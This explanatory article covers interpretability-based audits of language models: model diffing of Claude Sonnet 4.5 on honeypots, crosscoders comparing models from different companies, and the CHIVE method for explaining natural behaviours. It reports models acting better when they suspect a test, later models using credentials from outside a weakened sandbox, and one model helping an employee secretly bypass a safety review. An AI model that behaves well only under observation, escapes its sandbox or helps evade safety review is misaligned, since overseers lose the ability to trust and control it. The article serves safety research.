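By September 2025, Anthropic had used model diffing on a model it was about to release. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report that accompanied the model, describes using logit diff amplification to compare the model with an earlier training snapshot and with the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4. Many of the prompts were honeypots, scenarios that give the model an opportunity to misbehave. In one, the model learns from emails that the company will replace it unless revenue figures improve, and it has a chance to falsify them.

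Amplification made the model more likely to call a honeypot a test, and the amplified model often did so earlier in its reply. In a scenario about a plan to split up the model's monitoring system, ordinary Sonnet 4.5 began by analysing the projected savings. With $\alpha = 1$, the model began by saying that the scenario seemed designed to pressure it.

Ordinary Sonnet 4.5 already voiced such suspicions in more than 80% of its replies to a set of 100 honeypots, and Anthropic had noticed the increase before amplifying the model, so amplification wasn't needed to discover this tendency. The amplified replies suggest that the logits lean towards suspicion even when the model doesn't express it. A second finding, closer to what an untargeted audit would produce, was that the amplified model became blunt on other prompts, sometimes answering a user's false claim with "Let me offer a reality check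 here". Anthropic thinks this probably came from training the model to be less sycophantic, and takes it as a warning that too much of this training could make a model rude.

Anthropic also used a sparse autoencoder to compare the final model's activations with those of an early snapshot. On the honeypot prompts, the feature whose activation increased most was one for fake or suspicious content. The researchers measured this increase before the model had written anything, so it could not be due to the model's remarks about being tested. They still had to pick the meaningful features out of a mixed list. On scenarios about financial crime, for example, the feature that increased most was related to sexual roleplay, and others were related to the colons in structured data.

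Activations barely changed on ordinary documents, and the changes on everyday chat questions mostly concerned the conversation's format. The Activation Difference Lens and Diff Mining look for traces on this kind of text, so either might well have missed the growing suspicion of tests, which appeared on prompts that resemble tests.

To check whether the model's suspicion of being tested affected its behaviour, the researchers suppressed 14 directions in its activations that seemed to represent that suspicion. Ten were autoencoder features, and four came from contrasting pairs of prompts, such as descriptions of a real and a fictional scenario. Suppressing any of the 14 made the model mention tests less often. Ordinary Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved on none of the 100 honeypots, but suppressing some of the directions raised the rate to as much as 8% or 9%. Suppressing ten random features produced no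 misbehaviour, so the effect doesn't seem to come from general damage to the model.

This is fairly strong evidence that the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising the tests. The smaller effects are less certain, since a model that misbehaves on none of 100 prompts could still have a true misbehaviour rate of up to about 3%. The researchers also chose the suppression strength that made the effects most visible. Even with the suspicion suppressed, the model never misbehaved more often than Sonnet 4, whose rate was about 11%. Anthropic points out that the result could occur without deliberate deception, because recognising a test might simply remind the model of its ethical principles.

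The logits and the activations both showed that suspicion had grown during training, but only the activation experiment tested how the model would behave without that suspicion.

### Audits of later Claude models

Anthropic continued to use interpretability tools in its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company applies them to questions without a known answer, such as whether the model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so, or is thinking about how its grader will score it. Most of the examples come with warnings about how far to trust the tools.

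The main test is still an automated audit of behaviour. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) describes an audit across thousands of simulated scenarios, in which Opus 5.5 got the best scores of any model so far. Anthropic had added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents. The outside organisations METR and Frontier Design also tested the model before its release.

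According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the two Claude models released in November more often suspected that they were being evaluated than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict, so it also relies on monitoring during training, reviews of how its own staff use the models, external testers and interpretability research.

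For the same release, Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. The drop may reflect better training, but some of it could come from the newer model recognising the scenarios as tests. The rates alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

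### Features that only one model has

Anthropic could compare Sonnet 4.5 with earlier snapshots of the same model. An auditor comparing models from different companies can't subtract their activations, because the 500th activation in one model doesn't correspond to the 500th in the other. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) addresses this problem with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on both models' activations at once.

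The crosscoder reads both models' activations on the same text and computes one strength for each feature. Every feature has two directions, $d_i^A$ for rebuilding the activations of model A and $d_i^B$ for those of model B. Comparing their lengths shows how far the feature belongs to A:

$$R_i^A = \frac{\lVert d_i^A\rVert}{\lVert d_i^A\rVert + \lVert d_i^B\rVert}$$

A value of 0.5 means that both models use the feature equally, and 1 means that only A uses it. Almost no feature reaches 1, because the crosscoder learns by rebuilding both models' activations and so gains more from a feature that helps with both. In a comparison of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, the 500 features most specific to Llama averaged only 0.89.

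Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserve some features for each model in advance. With $I_A$ and $I_B$ for the reserved sets, $I_S$ for the shared set and $f_i$ for a feature's strength, the crosscoder rebuilds the activations as

$$x^A \approx \sum_{i \in I_A \cup I_S} f_i\,d_i^A, \qquad x^B \approx \sum_{i \in I_B \cup I_S} f_i\,d_i^B$$

On artificial data with known concepts, this version recovered more of the concepts that only one model had. It also raised more false alarms, which the researchers accept because an auditor can check them but would never see a feature that the method missed.

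They trained the crosscoder on 100 million pairs of activations from web pages and chats, and ran two comparisons: Llama with Qwen, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a small DeepSeek model. These are the main features they report:

| Feature | Found only in | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Qwen, DeepSeek | Strengthening it produces propaganda, and weakening it produces franker answers about topics such as Tiananmen Square |
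| American exceptionalism | Llama | Strengthening it turns a balanced answer into a claim of American superiority |
| ChatGPT identity | GPT-OSS | Strengthening it makes the model claim to be ChatGPT |
| Copyright refusal | GPT-OSS | Strengthening it makes the model refuse a sandwich recipe on copyright grounds, and weakening it stops such refusals |

Steering shows that a feature influences behaviour, but not that the other model lacks it. To test that, Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a separate linear map from one model's activations to the other's. They used the map to translate each feature's direction, steered both models and had Claude Opus 4.1 rate how similar the replies were. All the features in the table got the lowest similarity rating. This means the map found no direction in Llama with the same effect, although Llama may still contain information about the Communist Party's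 positions.

The second Communist Party feature is weaker confirmation than it seems, because DeepSeek built its small model on one of Qwen's and the model may have inherited the feature. Earlier research had also led the researchers to expect political features, and they selected potentially concerning features by their descriptions before testing them. Copyright refusal is the best example of an untargeted discovery, since they didn't know about this difference beforehand. An auditor with text access could have found it by asking both models for song lyrics, but only after thinking of copyright.

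Most of the reserved features didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. Reserving 5% of the crosscoder's 131,072 features gives about 6,500, so the auditor needs a way to filter them. The results also varied with the random starting point. In three training runs, the general Communist Party feature appeared every time, but the American exceptionalism feature appeared only twice. If each run has a two-in-three chance of finding a feature, three runs would all miss it about 4% of the time, compared with 33% for a single run.

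Early attempts to compare a base model with its own finetuned version worked less well, and Jiralerspong and Bricken leave the reasons for future research. The method is so far more promising for comparing different companies' models than for finding what a particular finetuning run changed.

### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

An auditor who notices odd behaviour in an ordinary model can test an explanation for it by changing the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues automated this with a method called CHIVE. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B explained a short random-number function, `randomNum(max, min)`. In 26 of 30 replies, it gave the range of `randomNum(10, 2)` as 2 to 9, when the code returns values from 2 to 11. When the investigator renamed the parameters to `a` and `b`, the mistake appeared in only one of 30 replies, so the original names had caused most of the errors.

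CHIVE finds such cases in four steps:

1. The target model answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real chatbot conversations, 30 times each.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the replies and picks out unexpected behaviours that appear in at least 30% of the replies to a prompt.
3. An investigator agent edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour appears after each edit.
4. A judge checks whether these experiments support the agent's explanation.

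The first two steps form an untargeted audit that uses only text access. For Gemma, 4,714 prompts led to 1,408 investigations, at about $1.90 each. Some of the behaviours matter for safety. In one case, a model helped an employee secretly bypass a safety review because its instructions included the phrase "direct, honest, and bold". Without that phrase, it always raised concerns or declined to do so. But the 30% threshold excludes rare behaviours.

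Karvonen and colleagues then used the experiments to test whether internal tools help explain these behaviours. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour's rate by at least 30 percentage points. The researchers counted this claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. The false claims were hard to dismiss because the investigator had thought each one plausible enough to test.

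In some runs, Opus could also query a tool that reads the target's activations up to five times. The tool was an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a natural-language autoencoder (which describes each activation in ordinary sentences). The researchers repeated the test with two other predictors. The scores below are for 1,294 claims about Gemma. Each score is the chance that the predictor rated a random true claim as more probable than a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

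| Predictor | Conversation only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two of them made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The result was the same with a smaller target model, with different numbers of requests, and after an AI agent tried overnight to improve how the predictor used the tools.

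The tools usually described both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. Among 479 true claims, the natural-language autoencoder's output stated the cause outright for only three. The output could also mislead. In one conversation, the user hadn't named a Twitch channel, and Gemma copied "xqc" from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's output at that point described famous streamers, so Opus wrongly concluded that changing the default wouldn't affect Gemma's choice. Without the autoencoder, Opus had found that the name appeared nowhere else in the prompt.

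Karvonen and colleagues suggest that natural behaviours can be harder to spot in a model's internals than planted ones. A narrowly finetuned model may internally represent a concept such as submarines during a conversation about something else, and an auditor can notice that it doesn't belong. Gemma's mistake about `randomNum` came from words already in the prompt, so nothing looked out of place.

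This is good evidence against these three tools for this task, but it doesn't cover every use of internals. The predictors had no base model for comparison and couldn't read weights or use gradients, the most useful internal signal in the *Pando* benchmark. Karvonen and colleagues also excluded steering, because changing the model's activations comes close to running the experiment the predictors are supposed to forecast. As in *Pando*, the predictors knew in advance which behaviour to explain.

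Researchers often defend such tools as a source of ideas, even if the ideas need checking. Karvonen and colleagues took four cases from the work that introduced natural-language autoencoders and described each behaviour to two older Claude models without giving the cause. In one case, a model had answered an English prompt in Russian because its finetuning data paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. For every case, the correct cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, which may have made guessing easier, but a capable language model can apparently suggest many of these explanations without seeing any activations.

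Asking the model about itself may not add much either. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to predict how edits would change its own behaviour, and trained a Llama model on the same data about Qwen. They also ran the experiment with the roles reversed. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. Another group had found that the same two models did predict themselves better, but in a narrower test, so the question remains open.

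Most of these behaviours have a cause that an auditor can remove from the prompt, which is why CHIVE can check its explanations without ground truth. A model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested is harder to isolate. Making a honeypot more realistic may also change how tempting it is, so a change in the model's behaviour could come from either the realism or the temptation.
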